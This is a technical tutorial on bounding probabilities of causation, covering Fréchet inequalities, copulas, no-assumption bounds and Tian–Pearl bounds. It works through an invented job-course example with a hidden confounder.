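# Bounding counterfactual outcome probabilities when a confounder is hidden

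## What is being bounded, and why can data not settle it?

A counterfactual outcome is the outcome that a person, or any other unit of study, would have had under a treatment the unit did not receive. For example, a doctor may wonder whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it, and a judge in a lawsuit over a side effect may have to decide whether the patient would have stayed well without the product. Nobody observes such outcomes, so we can at most give them a probability. Often the data only narrow this probability to an interval, whose ends are called its bounds.

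The width of the interval depends on what the data lack. They may omit a latent confounder, a variable such as motivation or severity of illness that influences both who gets the treatment and how things turn out. A more basic gap, which no study design can fill, is that we observe each unit's outcome under only one treatment. The two gaps call for different remedies, though they are easy to confuse because both leave an interval instead of a single number.

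### Potential outcomes and response types

The treatment T is 1 for treated units and 0 for untreated ones, and the outcome Y is 1 if good and 0 if bad. In the potential-outcomes model, every unit has two outcomes, Y1 if it is treated and Y0 if it is not. According to *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* (Greenland and Robins, 2009), Jerzy Neyman formalised the model in 1923, and it was established in the statistics of experiments by the 1930s. Donald Rubin named the model in the 1970s and recast causal inference as a missing-data problem.

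A consistency rule ties the pair to what researchers see. The observed outcome equals the potential outcome for the treatment the unit in fact received:

Y = T·Y1 + (1 − T)·Y0.

The rule reveals Y1 and hides Y0 for a treated unit, and does the reverse for an untreated one. The model also assumes that one unit's outcome does not depend on another unit's treatment. (With few vacancies in a town, a job course could break this assumption, since a trained applicant may take the post an untrained one would have got.)

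In this model, both outcomes exist before the treatment, and the treatment only determines which one is observed. Some critics have found that odd. Greenland and Robins answer that the critics gave no real example in which the model produced misleading results. But they also insist, as much of the literature did not, that the treatment should be a condition that could have been different, since otherwise the unobserved outcome makes little sense.

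In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called the impossibility of seeing both outcomes in one case the "fundamental problem of causal inference". *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) points out that although T, Y1 and Y0 have a joint distribution, nobody can ever draw a sample from it. Trying both treatments in turn does not solve this problem without further assumptions, because a person who takes a course next year is no longer in the position she was in this year.

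With two values for each potential outcome there are four kinds of unit.

| Response type | Y1 | Y0 | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 | good outcome either way |
| Never | 0 | 0 | bad outcome either way |
| Helped | 1 | 0 | good outcome only if treated |
| Harmed | 0 | 1 | good outcome only if untreated |

The names of the four types vary by field. In *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies*, Peña (2023) describes patients as immune, doomed, causal or preventive. For *Partial counterfactual identification and uplift modeling*, Verhelst, Mercier and colleagues (2022) worked with a telecom company that wanted to stop customers from leaving. They call the types the sure thing, the lost cause, the persuadable and the do-not-disturb, who leaves only if the company contacts them.

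The share of helped units in the population is P(Y1=1, Y0=0), the probability of benefit, which much of the literature calls the probability of necessity and sufficiency. The share of harmed units is P(Y1=0, Y0=1), the probability of harm. Together they make up the disagreement probability, the chance that a unit's two potential outcomes differ. All of these are joint probabilities, since they concern two potential outcomes of the same unit. A marginal probability concerns one potential outcome alone, and it is a sum over two types:

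P(Y1=1) = always + helped

P(Y0=1) = always + harmed

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the "always" group and leaves the share helped minus the share harmed. That difference is the average treatment effect, which most studies report. An average effect of zero may mean that the treatment affects no one, or that it helps a third of the population and harms another third.

### A job course with a hidden confounder

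The example used from here on is invented. Half of a population attends a job course, and a year later a survey records who has work.

| | Employed | Not employed |
|---|---|---|
| Attended | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Did not attend | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Among attenders, 60% have work (0.30 out of 0.50), twice the 30% rate among the others. Motivation, which nobody measured, affects both attendance and employment, so this difference may not be the effect of the course. Suppose a randomised experiment in the same population finds that 45% would have work if everyone took the course (P(Y1=1) = 0.45) and 50% would if nobody took it (P(Y0=1) = 0.50). The course would then lower employment by 5 percentage points.

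The two sets of figures are consistent, and reconciling them shows the confounder's effect. If nobody took the course, half the population would have work. Non-attenders with work make up 0.15 of the population, so attenders with work must make up the other 0.35. That means 70% of attenders would have work without the course, compared with 30% of non-attenders. The raw gap of 30 points is this 40-point head start minus the 10 points by which the course lowered employment among those who chose it. Greenland and Robins define confounding as this kind of baseline difference between groups, which gets mixed into the apparent effect.

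The arithmetic also assumes that being sent on the course has the same effect as choosing it. Deja (2026), in *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation*, points out that this assumption can fail, for instance when people get satisfaction from receiving the treatment they prefer.

Unconfoundedness is the assumption that rules out such a head start. It holds when, among units with the same covariates X (variables measured before the treatment), T carries no information about Y1 or about Y0. The rate among the treated then equals the rate everyone with those covariates would have if treated:

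P(Y1=1 | X=x) = P(Y=1 | T=1, X=x),

and likewise for Y0. Ignorability and exogeneity are other names for it. In the job-course data it fails badly, and nothing in the survey table would have given that away.

Economists have faced the same problem with a real programme. The National Supported Work demonstration in the United States provided up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, and assigned places at random. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes how Robert LaLonde used it in 1986 to test the methods of the time. The experimental estimate of the gain in men's 1978 earnings was about $886. When LaLonde replaced the control group with men from national surveys, the estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative. The survey men had earned about $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, compared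 with about $3,000 for the men in the experiment.

Those earlier earnings were on record, so later researchers could adjust for them. Imbens and Xu restrict the comparison to similar people and find that modern methods then give answers close to one another. They also run a placebo test, estimating the "effect" of the training on earnings from before it began, where the true effect is zero. The results generally do not support unconfoundedness. Agreement between the methods is therefore weak evidence that no hidden confounder remains, because the same unrecorded difference can bias them all.

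A latent confounder can be a known variable that is missing from the data. In a hypothetical medical example from Peña, everyone agrees that membership of a minority group affects both treatment and survival, but the law forbids storing it. A latent confounder can also affect the outcome and a mediator, a variable through which the treatment works, without affecting the treatment itself.

### What a perfect experiment leaves open

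Randomisation removes the confounding because a coin toss decides who attends, which makes attendance independent of motivation and everything else that came before it, including the pair (Y1, Y0). The groups may still differ by chance in a particular trial, but a large imbalance becomes less probable as they grow. With enough people, the experiment can estimate both marginal probabilities accurately, here 0.45 and 0.50.

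The two marginal probabilities do not determine the four shares. Together with the requirement that the shares add up to 1, they give only three equations for four unknowns. Here are two populations that satisfy all three equations.

| | Always | Never | Helped | Harmed | P(Y1=1) | P(Y0=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Population B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

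No experiment of this kind, however large, can distinguish A from B. The attendance survey cannot either, because either population can be split into attenders and non-attenders in a way that matches all four observed shares. In A the course changes the outcome for 15% of people, and an employment office might reasonably drop it. But in B it changes the outcome for 45%, and finding out in advance which fifth of people it helps could be valuable. The Fréchet inequalities, which limit a joint probability by its marginal probabilities, determine how far apart two such populations can be.

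Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, make the general point that frequency data alone do not identify such probabilities, "even under condition of no confounding". Weak unconfoundedness means that treatment T is independent of Y1 and of Y0 separately, while strong unconfoundedness means that T is independent of the pair. Tian and Pearl show that replacing the weak assumption with the strong one does not change the range for the probability of benefit. Independence between treatment and the pair does not determine how Y1 and Y0 are related to each other.

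Peña's medical case shows that the two gaps are separate. If the analyst had everything the law withheld, the size of the minority group and the survival rates within each group, the marginal probabilities would follow: 42% would survive if treated and 12% if untreated. The share of patients whom the treatment saves would still be undetermined, because the model gives the chance of survival under each treatment but not the mechanism that decides which patients survive under both.

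Clements, Heckman and Smith (1994), in *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments*, reached the same conclusion about programme evaluation: even under ideal conditions, an experiment generally determines the mean impact of a programme but not the distribution of impacts, unless everyone responds in the same way, as the conventional model assumes. Once they allowed responses to differ, the data fitted a wide variety of distributions. In earnings and employment data on adult women from a job-training experiment, the results looked plausible only when they assumed a strong positive dependence between outcomes with and without the programme. They based that assumption on prior belief about how people behave, because the experiment could not show how the two outcomes were related.

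Some assumptions are strong enough to close the gap. In *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*, Shahn and Madigan (2025) ask whether mailings that raised average voter turnout in a field experiment also kept anyone from voting. Their method needs a covariate that is associated with Y0 but, among people with the same Y0, is unrelated to Y1. Each level of the covariate then gives an equation in the same two unknowns, P(Y1=1 | Y0=0) and P(Y1=1 | Y0=1), and two suitably different levels are enough to solve for them. But they argue that the assumptions could hold exactly only in unusual settings, so it is worth asking first what one can say without them.

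### Partial identification, valid bounds and sharp bounds

If each arm of the job-course experiment grew from 1,000 people to 100,000, the usual 95% margin of error on each employment rate would shrink from about 3 percentage points to about 0.3. But populations A and B would fit the results as well as before, so the share of people helped could still be 5% or 20%.

*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) traces the distinction between statistical and identification problems to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed imagining that we know the distribution of the observable data exactly and then asking what remains unknown. More observations reduce statistical problems but not identification problems, which only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can ease. The experiment provided a different kind of data from the attendance survey, and this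 removed the ambiguity that motivation had caused. No kind of data records both potential outcomes for one person at one time, so to learn about their joint probability, researchers mostly have to rely on assumptions or on data that constrain it indirectly.

A quantity is partially identified when unlimited data would determine a range for it but not its exact value. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes a method for such cases, in which researchers start with the range that the data alone allow, then add assumptions one at a time and report how much each one narrows it. The range may shrink to a single value, but that is not the goal.

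Not every range is equally good, and two terms from Jonzon, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Adding covariates to bounds*, mark the difference. Write P for a full distribution, including the parts nobody observes, o(P) for its observable part, and θ(P) for the quantity of interest, such as the share helped. A lower bound L is a formula that uses only the observable part. It is valid if

L(o(P)) ≤ θ(P) for every P that the assumptions allow.

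A valid lower bound L is sharp if it can't be raised without further information. Formally, for every observable distribution and every ε > 0, the assumptions must allow some P that has that observable distribution and satisfies θ(P) < L + ε. For an upper bound U, the condition is θ(P) > U − ε.

The interval from 0 to 1 is valid for any probability but uninformative. For the job course, any valid interval for the share helped must contain both 0.05 and 0.20, because populations A and B both fit the data. It must also contain every value in between, because mixtures of A and B fit too. To prove that an interval is sharp, one must construct populations like these at its endpoints, or arbitrarily close to them. A wider interval that contains the sharp one is still valid, and it is often easier to derive. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) makes this validity explicit in its definition. A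 wider interval is sometimes enough, for instance when the only question is whether a policy does any harm on average.

A bound is sharp only relative to particular data and assumptions. Jonzon and colleagues warn that the word "sharp" is misleading when authors leave these unstated, because a bound that is sharp under few assumptions can stop being sharp when another is added, even though it remains valid. The share of people helped by the job course therefore has several sharp intervals, depending on the data used. The attendance survey alone gives a wide interval, the experiment's two rates give a narrower one, and combining both sources can give an interval narrower than either.

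## What do two marginal probabilities say about the joint probability?

Suppose the job-course experiment was large enough that we can ignore sampling error. Let a = P(Y0=1) = 0.50 be the share of people who would have work without the course, and b = P(Y1=1) = 0.45 the share who would have work with it. How tightly do a and b bound the shares of people helped and harmed if we assume nothing about how a person's two outcomes are related?

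### The Fréchet inequalities

The four response types form a two-by-two table. If t is the share of the "always" type, then t and the row and column totals determine the other three cells.

| | Y0=1 | Y0=0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y1=1 | always: t | helped: b − t | b |
| Y1=0 | harmed: a − t | never: 1 − a − b + t | 1 − b |
| Total | a | 1 − a | 1 |

Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, describe the problem in the same way, with one free number. No share can be negative. The "helped" and "harmed" cells therefore require t ≤ b and t ≤ a, and the other two require t ≥ 0 and t ≥ a + b − 1. Together these conditions are the Fréchet inequalities:

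max{0, a + b − 1} ≤ P(Y1=1, Y0=1) ≤ min{a, b}.

The proof assumes nothing about treatments, so the inequalities hold for any two events. The probability that both events occur is at most the smaller of their two probabilities, and it must be above zero if those probabilities add up to more than 1.

In 1854, George Boole published both limits for the number of things that belong to two classes at once. He credited the lower limit to Augustus De Morgan, whose example was that if most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats, some must have both. Maurice Fréchet derived the inequalities for probabilities in 1935 and extended them to whole distributions in 1951. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) write in *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* that Boole studied the question as a problem in logic, while Fréchet studied it as a coupling problem, which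 asks how two given distributions can be joined into one.

Each of the four response types is an overlap of two events, so the same argument bounds them all.

| Response type | Lower bound | Upper bound | Job course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | max{0, a + b − 1} | min{a, b} | 0 to 0.45 |
| Never | max{0, 1 − a − b} | min{1 − a, 1 − b} | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| Helped (benefit) | max{0, b − a} | min{b, 1 − a} | 0 to 0.45 |
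| Harmed (harm) | max{0, a − b} | min{a, 1 − b} | 0.05 to 0.50 |

All four intervals have the same width, because each cell equals t or −t plus a constant. To find the width, take the interval for t. If a + b ≤ 1, its lower end is 0 and the width is the smaller of a and b. If a + b > 1, the width is min{a, b} − (a + b − 1), which equals 1 − max{a, b}. In both cases this comes to

width = min{a, b, 1 − a, 1 − b}.

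The width therefore never exceeds one half, and it is close to that maximum for the job course. It is small only when one of the outcomes is nearly certain. If only 2% of people would find work without the course, none of the four intervals could be wider than 2 percentage points. If nobody would find work without it, the experiment would determine the share helped exactly.

### Two extreme populations

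These intervals are sharp if populations consistent with the experiment can reach their ends. Suppose 100 people represent the whole population, and only persons 1 to 50 would have work without the course. The experiment shows that 45 people would have work with the course, but not which 45. The two outcomes agree as often as possible if these are persons 1 to 45, and as rarely as possible if they are persons 56 to 100.

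| | Always | Never | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree as often as possible | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Agree as rarely as possible | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Both rows reproduce the experiment's two rates, and together they reach both ends of all four intervals. Sliding the block of 45 people from one end of the line to the other produces every overlap between the two extremes. So no valid formula that uses only a and b could give a narrower interval.

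The course affects individuals very differently in the two populations. In the first, it helps nobody, prevents 5% of people from having a job, and makes no difference to the rest. In the second, it puts 45% of people into work and prevents another 50% from having a job. A caseworker would want to keep everyone in the first population off the course, but in the second would want to know whom it would help and whom it would harm.

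With the two marginal probabilities fixed, any one of the four shares also determines the other three. Benefit minus harm must equal the average effect of −0.05, so a defender of the course can't combine the highest benefit in the table (0.45) with the lowest harm (0.05).

### How often the two outcomes differ

The disagreement probability is the sum of the "helped" and "harmed" cells, a + b − 2t. It is smallest when t is as large as possible and largest when t is as small as possible, which gives the sharp range

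|a − b| ≤ P(Y1≠Y0) ≤ min{a + b, 2 − a − b}.

The experiment is compatible with the job course changing the outcome for anywhere from 5% to 95% of the people who take it. The lower end is the size of the average effect, since an average change of 5 percentage points requires at least 5% of people to change. The upper end depends on how common the outcomes are, and a small average effect does not lower it. If the outcome rate were exactly 50% both with and without the course, the average effect would be zero, and the course could affect nobody or everybody.

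Zhang and Richardson show how general this is by asking for a prediction interval for the individual effect Y1 − Y0, which can be −1, 0 or 1. They require the interval to contain the effect for at least 95% of people, whatever the true joint distribution is. If the success rates in both arms of a trial lie between 5% and 95%, the only interval that qualifies is the one from −1 to 1, which contains every possible effect. No narrower interval qualifies because more than 5% of people could be helped and more than 5% could be harmed.

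Their work also includes the opposite case, in which the individual effects are nearly settled even though the treatment works on average. They simulate a trial with 50,000 participants in which the treatment cures 3% of people and hurts 1%. The success rates are 3.03% with treatment and 1.04% without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the average effect, from 1.7 to 2.2 percentage points, excludes zero. Rare outcomes make the bounds narrow, whatever the size of the average effect. Here the two rates add up to about 4.1%, so the treatment can change the outcome for at most that share of people, and a prediction of "no effect" is right for at least 95%.

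### Why assuming independence gives a number but no evidence

One shortcut is to assume that Y1 and Y0 are independent, which makes the joint probability the product of the marginal probabilities. The share helped by the course would then be 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225, the share harmed 0.275 and the disagreement probability 0.50. Zhang and Richardson remark that the fundamental problem of causal inference would not exist under independence. They also note that Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès assume independence in the numerical experiments of their well-known 2021 paper on individual effects.

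The figure of 0.225 depends entirely on the assumption. The experimental data are equally consistent with a share of 0, 0.10 or 0.45. Randomisation does not justify the assumption, because it does not determine how the two outcomes are related.

Independence is also hard to believe here, because the same motivation that helps a person find work without the course presumably helps after it too. Suppose that half the population is motivated, with employment rates of 80% without the course and 75% with it, and that the rates for the other half are 20% and 15%. The overall rates are again 50% and 45%. If we now assume independence within each half, the share helped is 0.15 among the motivated and 0.12 among the rest, or 0.135 overall. That is a good deal less than 0.225, and the two answers cannot both be right. Anyone who assumes independence has to say at what level it holds, and the marginal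 probabilities offer no guidance on that. (Doubling the disagreement probability computed under independence does give a valid upper bound, which designers of fair classifiers have used, but for the job course it comes to 1 and excludes nothing.)

### Copulas and rank preservation

Many outcomes, such as earnings or blood pressure, are not yes-or-no. For these, the distribution functions F1(y) = P(Y1 ≤ y) and F0(y) = P(Y0 ≤ y) take the place of the two marginal probabilities. "Y1 is at most y1" and "Y0 is at most y0" are two events like any others, so for every pair of thresholds

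max{0, F1(y1) + F0(y0) − 1} ≤ P(Y1 ≤ y1, Y0 ≤ y0) ≤ min{F1(y1), F0(y0)}.

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. *The importance of being the upper bound in the bivariate family* credits Fréchet with proving them in 1951. Wassily Hoeffding had already shown in 1940 that the correlation between two variables must lie between the values it takes at the lower and upper bounds.

What the marginal distributions leave open has a name of its own. By Sklar's theorem, which *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) applies to potential outcomes, any joint distribution can be written as

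P(Y1 ≤ y1, Y0 ≤ y0) = C(F1(y1), F0(y0)),

where the function C is called a copula. With continuous outcomes, the copula is the joint distribution of a person's two ranks, one among everybody's outcomes with the treatment and one among everybody's outcomes without it. An experiment determines F1 and F0 and leaves C free between max{0, u + v − 1} and min{u, v}. (Applying these limits among people with the same covariates and then averaging can tighten them.)

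At the upper extreme, called rank preservation, everyone has the same rank in both distributions. A person who would be at the 30th percentile of earnings without the course would also be at the 30th percentile with it. The formula Y1 = F1⁻¹(F0(Y0)) then gives the missing outcome from the observed one, where F1⁻¹ converts a rank back into an amount. At the lower extreme, the ranks are reversed, so the highest earner without the course would be the lowest earner with it.

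Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes*, use comonotonicity, a generalisation of rank preservation that also covers outcomes with ties. It requires that anyone who would do better than another person without the treatment would do no worse than that person with it. For a yes-or-no outcome, they show that this is equivalent to the treatment harming nobody or helping nobody. The job course has a negative average effect, so under this assumption it would help nobody, and the shares would be those of the first extreme population. We still wouldn't know which 5 of the 50 people with work would lose it.

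Rank preservation may be reasonable when two treatments differ only in dose or method of delivery, as Kawakami and Tian suggest. Their case for rank reversal is weaker, because their example, remedial teaching that mostly benefits weak students, could narrow the gap between students without changing their order. Reversal would require the weakest students to overtake the strongest. They accept that data generally cannot test either assumption, so researchers have to justify one from knowledge of the subject, as Clements, Heckman and Smith did.

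### Averages and shares of individual effects

An invented example shows how much depends on the copula. Three equally large groups of people would earn 10, 20 and 30 (in thousands) without a programme. With it, one group would earn 12, another 22 and another 32, but we can't tell from the experiment which group would earn which amount. Here are three ways to match the earnings without the programme to the earnings with it.

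| Earnings without | With, ranks preserved | With, ranks reversed | With, ranks shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 (+2) | 32 (+22) | 32 (+22) |
| 20 | 22 (+2) | 22 (+2) | 12 (−8) |
| 30 | 32 (+2) | 12 (−18) | 22 (−8) |

The average gain is 2 in every column. The variance of the individual gains is 0 if the programme preserves ranks and about 267 if it reverses them, and every other matching gives a value within that range. Kawakami and Tian prove a general version of this for the average of a function g(Y1, Y0). The function is supermodular if raising one outcome adds at least as much to g when the other outcome is high as when it is low, as is true of the product Y1·Y0. If g is bounded and supermodular, rank reversal gives the sharp lower bound on its average and rank preservation gives the sharp upper bound. If g has the opposite property, as the squared difference (Y1 − Y0)² does, rank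 preservation gives the lower bound and rank reversal the upper.

They use this result to obtain sharp bounds on the variance of individual effects and what they believe are the first bounds on averages of the ratio Y1/Y0. They also bound odd powers of the difference Y1 − Y0, which are needed to measure how lopsided the effects are, but these bounds are valid rather than sharp.

The share of people who lose from a treatment does not fit this pattern. In the table, nobody loses if ranks stay the same and a third of people lose if ranks reverse, but two thirds lose in the last column, which lies between those extremes. The same can happen in a group of 100 people whose earnings would be 10, 20 and so on up to 1,000 without the programme, and 12, 22 and so on up to 1,002 with it. If the poorest person moved to the top and everyone else dropped one rank, 99 people would lose 8 each and the poorest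 would gain 992. An experimenter would see only that the earnings distribution had moved up by 2 at every point.

The sharp limits on such shares are the Makarov bounds, which *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) uses to measure harm. For continuous outcomes, the share with Y1 < Y0 is at least the largest amount by which F1 exceeds F0 at any point, and at most 1 minus the largest amount by which F0 exceeds F1. (Either amount counts as zero if there is no such point.) Outcomes with ties need more care. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2024) gives an example in which a widely used formula from 2010 gives a lower bound of 0 on a share whose sharp range is 0.2 to 0.5.

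### Questions about people with a known outcome

Lawyers and doctors often ask about people whose outcome they have already seen. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) considers people who received a treatment and reached a threshold c1, and asks how probable it is that they would have stayed below a threshold c0 without it. Under unconfoundedness, this probability is P(Y1 ≥ c1, Y0 < c0) divided by P(Y1 ≥ c1) among people with the same covariates. The Fréchet inequalities bound the numerator, and the data determine the denominator.

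One application of these bounds uses data on 4,642 births in Pennsylvania, with not smoking as the treatment. Among non-smokers whose baby weighed at least 3,000 grams, the estimated probability that the baby would have weighed under 2,500 grams had the mother smoked is between 6.3% and 14.3%. Assuming monotonicity, which here means that not smoking never lowers a baby's weight, reduces the upper bound to 8.8%. An interval remains because there are two separate thresholds, and monotonicity fixes the direction of each effect but not its size. With a yes-or-no outcome, the same assumption would give a single value.

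Chaoge and colleagues prefer to restrict the copula. They assume it is Gaussian, with a correlation ρ between the two outcomes that the data cannot determine, and let an expert supply a range for ρ. Their simulations give reason for caution. In nine settings with different true copulas, the plain Fréchet–Hoeffding interval always contained the true average probability, while the much narrower "expert" interval missed it every time. In one setting the true value was 0.197 and the expert interval ran from 0.272 to 0.344. The expert interval missed even in the three settings where the true copula was Gaussian, so a wrong shape cannot be the whole explanation. Chaoge and colleagues emphasise that the intervals changed little from one copula to another, but this stability is of limited value when the intervals miss the true probability.

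The bounds become uninformative if we ask about people with one exact value of a continuous outcome. People who would earn within a few pennies of 20,000 without the programme are such a small part of the population that all of them could be among the very highest earners with it, or all among the very lowest, without visibly changing either marginal distribution. As the group shrinks towards a single value, the range for its average earnings under the programme widens to run from the lowest possible earnings to the highest. Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model*, prove a result of this kind even for models in which the outcome depends smoothly on the hidden causes. To get an informative interval, they have to limit how sharply the sets of hidden causes that lead to the same outcome can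 bend, which is a further assumption that we cannot get from the experiment.

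## What remains known when a hidden confounder also obscures the marginal probabilities?

So far we have taken the two marginal probabilities, a = P(Y0=1) and b = P(Y1=1), from the experiment. Suppose instead that we have only the attendance survey. Because motivation can affect both attendance and employment, the 60% employment rate among attenders need not be the rate the whole population would have with the course. We can then determine only an interval for each marginal probability.

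### One marginal probability at a time

We can split the people who would have work with the course by whether they attended:

P(Y1=1) = P(T=1, Y1=1) + P(T=0, Y1=1).

By the consistency rule, the first term is the observed share of employed attenders, 0.30. The survey contains nothing about how non-attenders would have done on the course, so the second term could be anything from 0 to their whole share of the population, 0.50. Therefore

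P(T=1, Y=1) ≤ P(Y1=1) ≤ P(T=1, Y=1) + P(T=0),

which is 0.30 to 0.80 in the example. The same argument puts P(Y0=1) between 0.15 and 0.65. These are the no-assumption bounds, which the literature usually credits to James Robins and Charles Manski. The width of each interval is the share of people who took the other treatment. *Approximate Causal Effect Identification under Weak Confounding* (2023) shows, for treatments with any number of values, which populations lie at the ends. The upper end requires everyone who took another treatment to have the outcome under this one, and the lower end requires none of them to.

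The average effect lies between 0.30 − 0.65 = −0.35 and 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. The width of this interval is always 1, because the two groups with missing outcomes make up the whole population. The interval also always contains zero, so we can't tell from a survey like this one, however large, whether a treatment helps or harms on average unless we add an assumption.

### Benefit and harm from the survey alone

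The survey still puts bounds on the share of people whom the course helps, because each person's treatment and outcome rule out two of the four response types.

| Observed | Share | Possible types |
|---|---|---|
| Attended, employed | 0.30 | always or helped |
| Attended, not employed | 0.20 | never or harmed |
| Did not attend, employed | 0.15 | always or harmed |
| Did not attend, not employed | 0.35 | never or helped |

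Only employed attenders and unemployed non-attenders can belong to the helped type, so

0 ≤ P(Y1=1, Y0=0) ≤ P(T=1, Y=1) + P(T=0, Y=0) = 0.65.

Both ends are possible, since the survey would look the same whether everyone or no one in those two rows was of the helped type. By the same reasoning, the course harms at most 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 of the population. These two upper bounds always add to 1, because every row contains either a possible "helped" or a possible "harmed". From the survey alone, the disagreement probability could therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

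Combining sharp bounds on the parts of a quantity may not give a sharp bound on the whole. For example, the Fréchet upper bound on benefit is min{b, 1 − a}. The sharp no-assumption intervals allow b to be as high as 0.80 and a to be as low as 0.15, which gives min{0.80, 0.85} = 0.80. This bound is valid but not sharp. For b to be 0.80, all non-attenders would have to find work with the course, including the 15% of the population who had work without it. Those people would be of the "always" type, so the course would not have helped them. The Fréchet formula ignores this overlap because it uses only the totals a and b.

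### Adding an experiment on the same population

Suppose we now have both the survey and the experiment, and the experiment again gives b = 0.45 and a = 0.50. Tian and Pearl derived the sharp bounds for this case by computer algebra. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, derive the same bounds more simply, though they argue that nobody should use them to choose treatments. They treat the option a person would choose as a covariate. In the survey, people get what they choose, so attenders are the people who want the course.

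The earlier subtraction that reconciled the survey with the experiment also shows how each group would do under the option it did not choose. The entries below are shares of the whole population, and each group is half of that population.

| | Work with the course | Work without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attenders | 0.30 (observed) | 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35 |
| Non-attenders | 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 | 0.15 (observed) |

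We can apply the Fréchet inequalities to each group separately and add the results. Among attenders, the helped share is at most the smaller of 0.30 (work with the course) and 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15 (no work without it). Among non-attenders, it is at most the smaller of 0.15 and 0.35. The course therefore helps at most 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 of the population, compared with 0.45 from the experiment alone. The lower bound is 0 in each group, so benefit lies between 0 and 0.30. Since harm exceeds benefit by 0.05, harm lies between 0.05 and 0.35, and the disagreement probability lies between 0.05 and 0.65.

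A value of 0.45 is no longer possible because it would require everyone who would have work with the course to be out of work without it. Employed attenders make up 30% of the population, but attenders who would lack work without the course make up only 15%, so at least half of the employed attenders would have had work anyway.

In symbols, the upper bound is

min{P(T=1, Y=1), 1 − a − P(T=0, Y=0)} + min{b − P(T=1, Y=1), P(T=0, Y=0)},

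where the first minimum belongs to the attenders and the second to the non-attenders. A sum of two minima is the smallest of the four sums we can form by taking one entry from each. For the lower bound, the same calculation gives max{0, P(Y=1) − a} + max{0, b − P(Y=1)}, which is the largest of four sums. Written out, these are the Tian–Pearl bounds on the probability of benefit.

| Terms in the lower bound (take the largest) | Job course | Terms in the upper bound (take the smallest) | Job course |
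|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | b | 0.45 |
| b − a | −0.05 | 1 − a | 0.50 |
| P(Y=1) − a | −0.05 | P(T=1, Y=1) + P(T=0, Y=0) | 0.65 |
| b − P(Y=1) | 0 | b − a + P(T=1, Y=0) + P(T=0, Y=1) | 0.30 |

The first two terms on each side are the experimental bounds, and the third upper term is the survey's bound. The fourth upper term combines both sources and sets the upper bound here. Taking the overlap of the survey's interval (0 to 0.65) and the experiment's (0 to 0.45) would have missed it. The bounds are sharp because nobody belongs to both groups, so each group can reach its own extreme regardless of the other.

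### Why confounded data help

Confounding made the survey a poor guide to the average effect, but it also lets the survey narrow the interval for benefit. If attendance were unrelated to people's potential outcomes, attenders and non-attenders would have the same employment rate if everyone attended, and the same rate if no one did, so splitting the population by attendance would not narrow the interval. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) describes people's "whims" as proxies for hidden factors that may affect how they respond. Motivation is such a factor here, and attendance partly reveals it.

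Their simplest illustration is a drug trial in which 90% of patients survive with the drug and 90% survive without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% and kill 10%. Now suppose that all patients who are free to choose survive. The drug can't be inert, because if it were, 10% of these patients would have died whatever they chose. The Tian–Pearl bounds on benefit shrink to a single value, 10%, so the drug saves exactly 10% of patients and kills exactly 10%.

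However, confounding does not always narrow the bounds. The lower bound rises only if the average effect is positive in one group and negative in the other. In the job course, the average effect is −10 points among attenders and zero among non-attenders, so the lower bound does not change. The upper bound falls only if the two success rates add up to more than 1 in one group and less than 1 in the other. In the job course, they add up to 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30 among attenders and 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 among non-attenders, so the upper bound falls.

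In Peña's medical case, confounding is strong and the law forbids storing the confounder. The observational data alone put the share of patients saved by treatment between 0 and about 0.78. The marginal survival rates with and without treatment are enough to put it between 0.30 and 0.42. Adding the observational data does not narrow this range, because treatment raises average survival both among patients who got it and among those who did not, and in each group the survival rates with and without treatment add up to less than 1.

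A researcher who has run an experiment may want to know whether a survey is worth its cost. *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data* (Li and Pearl, 2022) calculates the average gain from a survey if every result compatible with the experiment is equally probable. For the job course's two rates, the average gain is about 0.21 at each end of the interval, while the actual gains are 0 and 0.15. If the two rates were 10% and 90%, the average gain would be only 0.01 at the lower end and 0.05 at the upper end. The average gain is greatest when both rates are 50%, which is also when the experimental interval is widest. These figures are a rough guide at best, because survey results are treated as equally probable only for convenience.

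### When the interval shrinks to a point

Mueller and Pearl's main example concerns a drug that raises survival from 21% to 49% in both men and women. In a later survey, 70% of each sex choose the drug. Among men, 70% survive whether or not they chose it. Among women, 27% of those who chose it survive, compared with 70% of those who avoided it. The survey data narrow the bounds to single values. The drug saves 28% of women and harms none, while it saves 49% of men and kills 21%.

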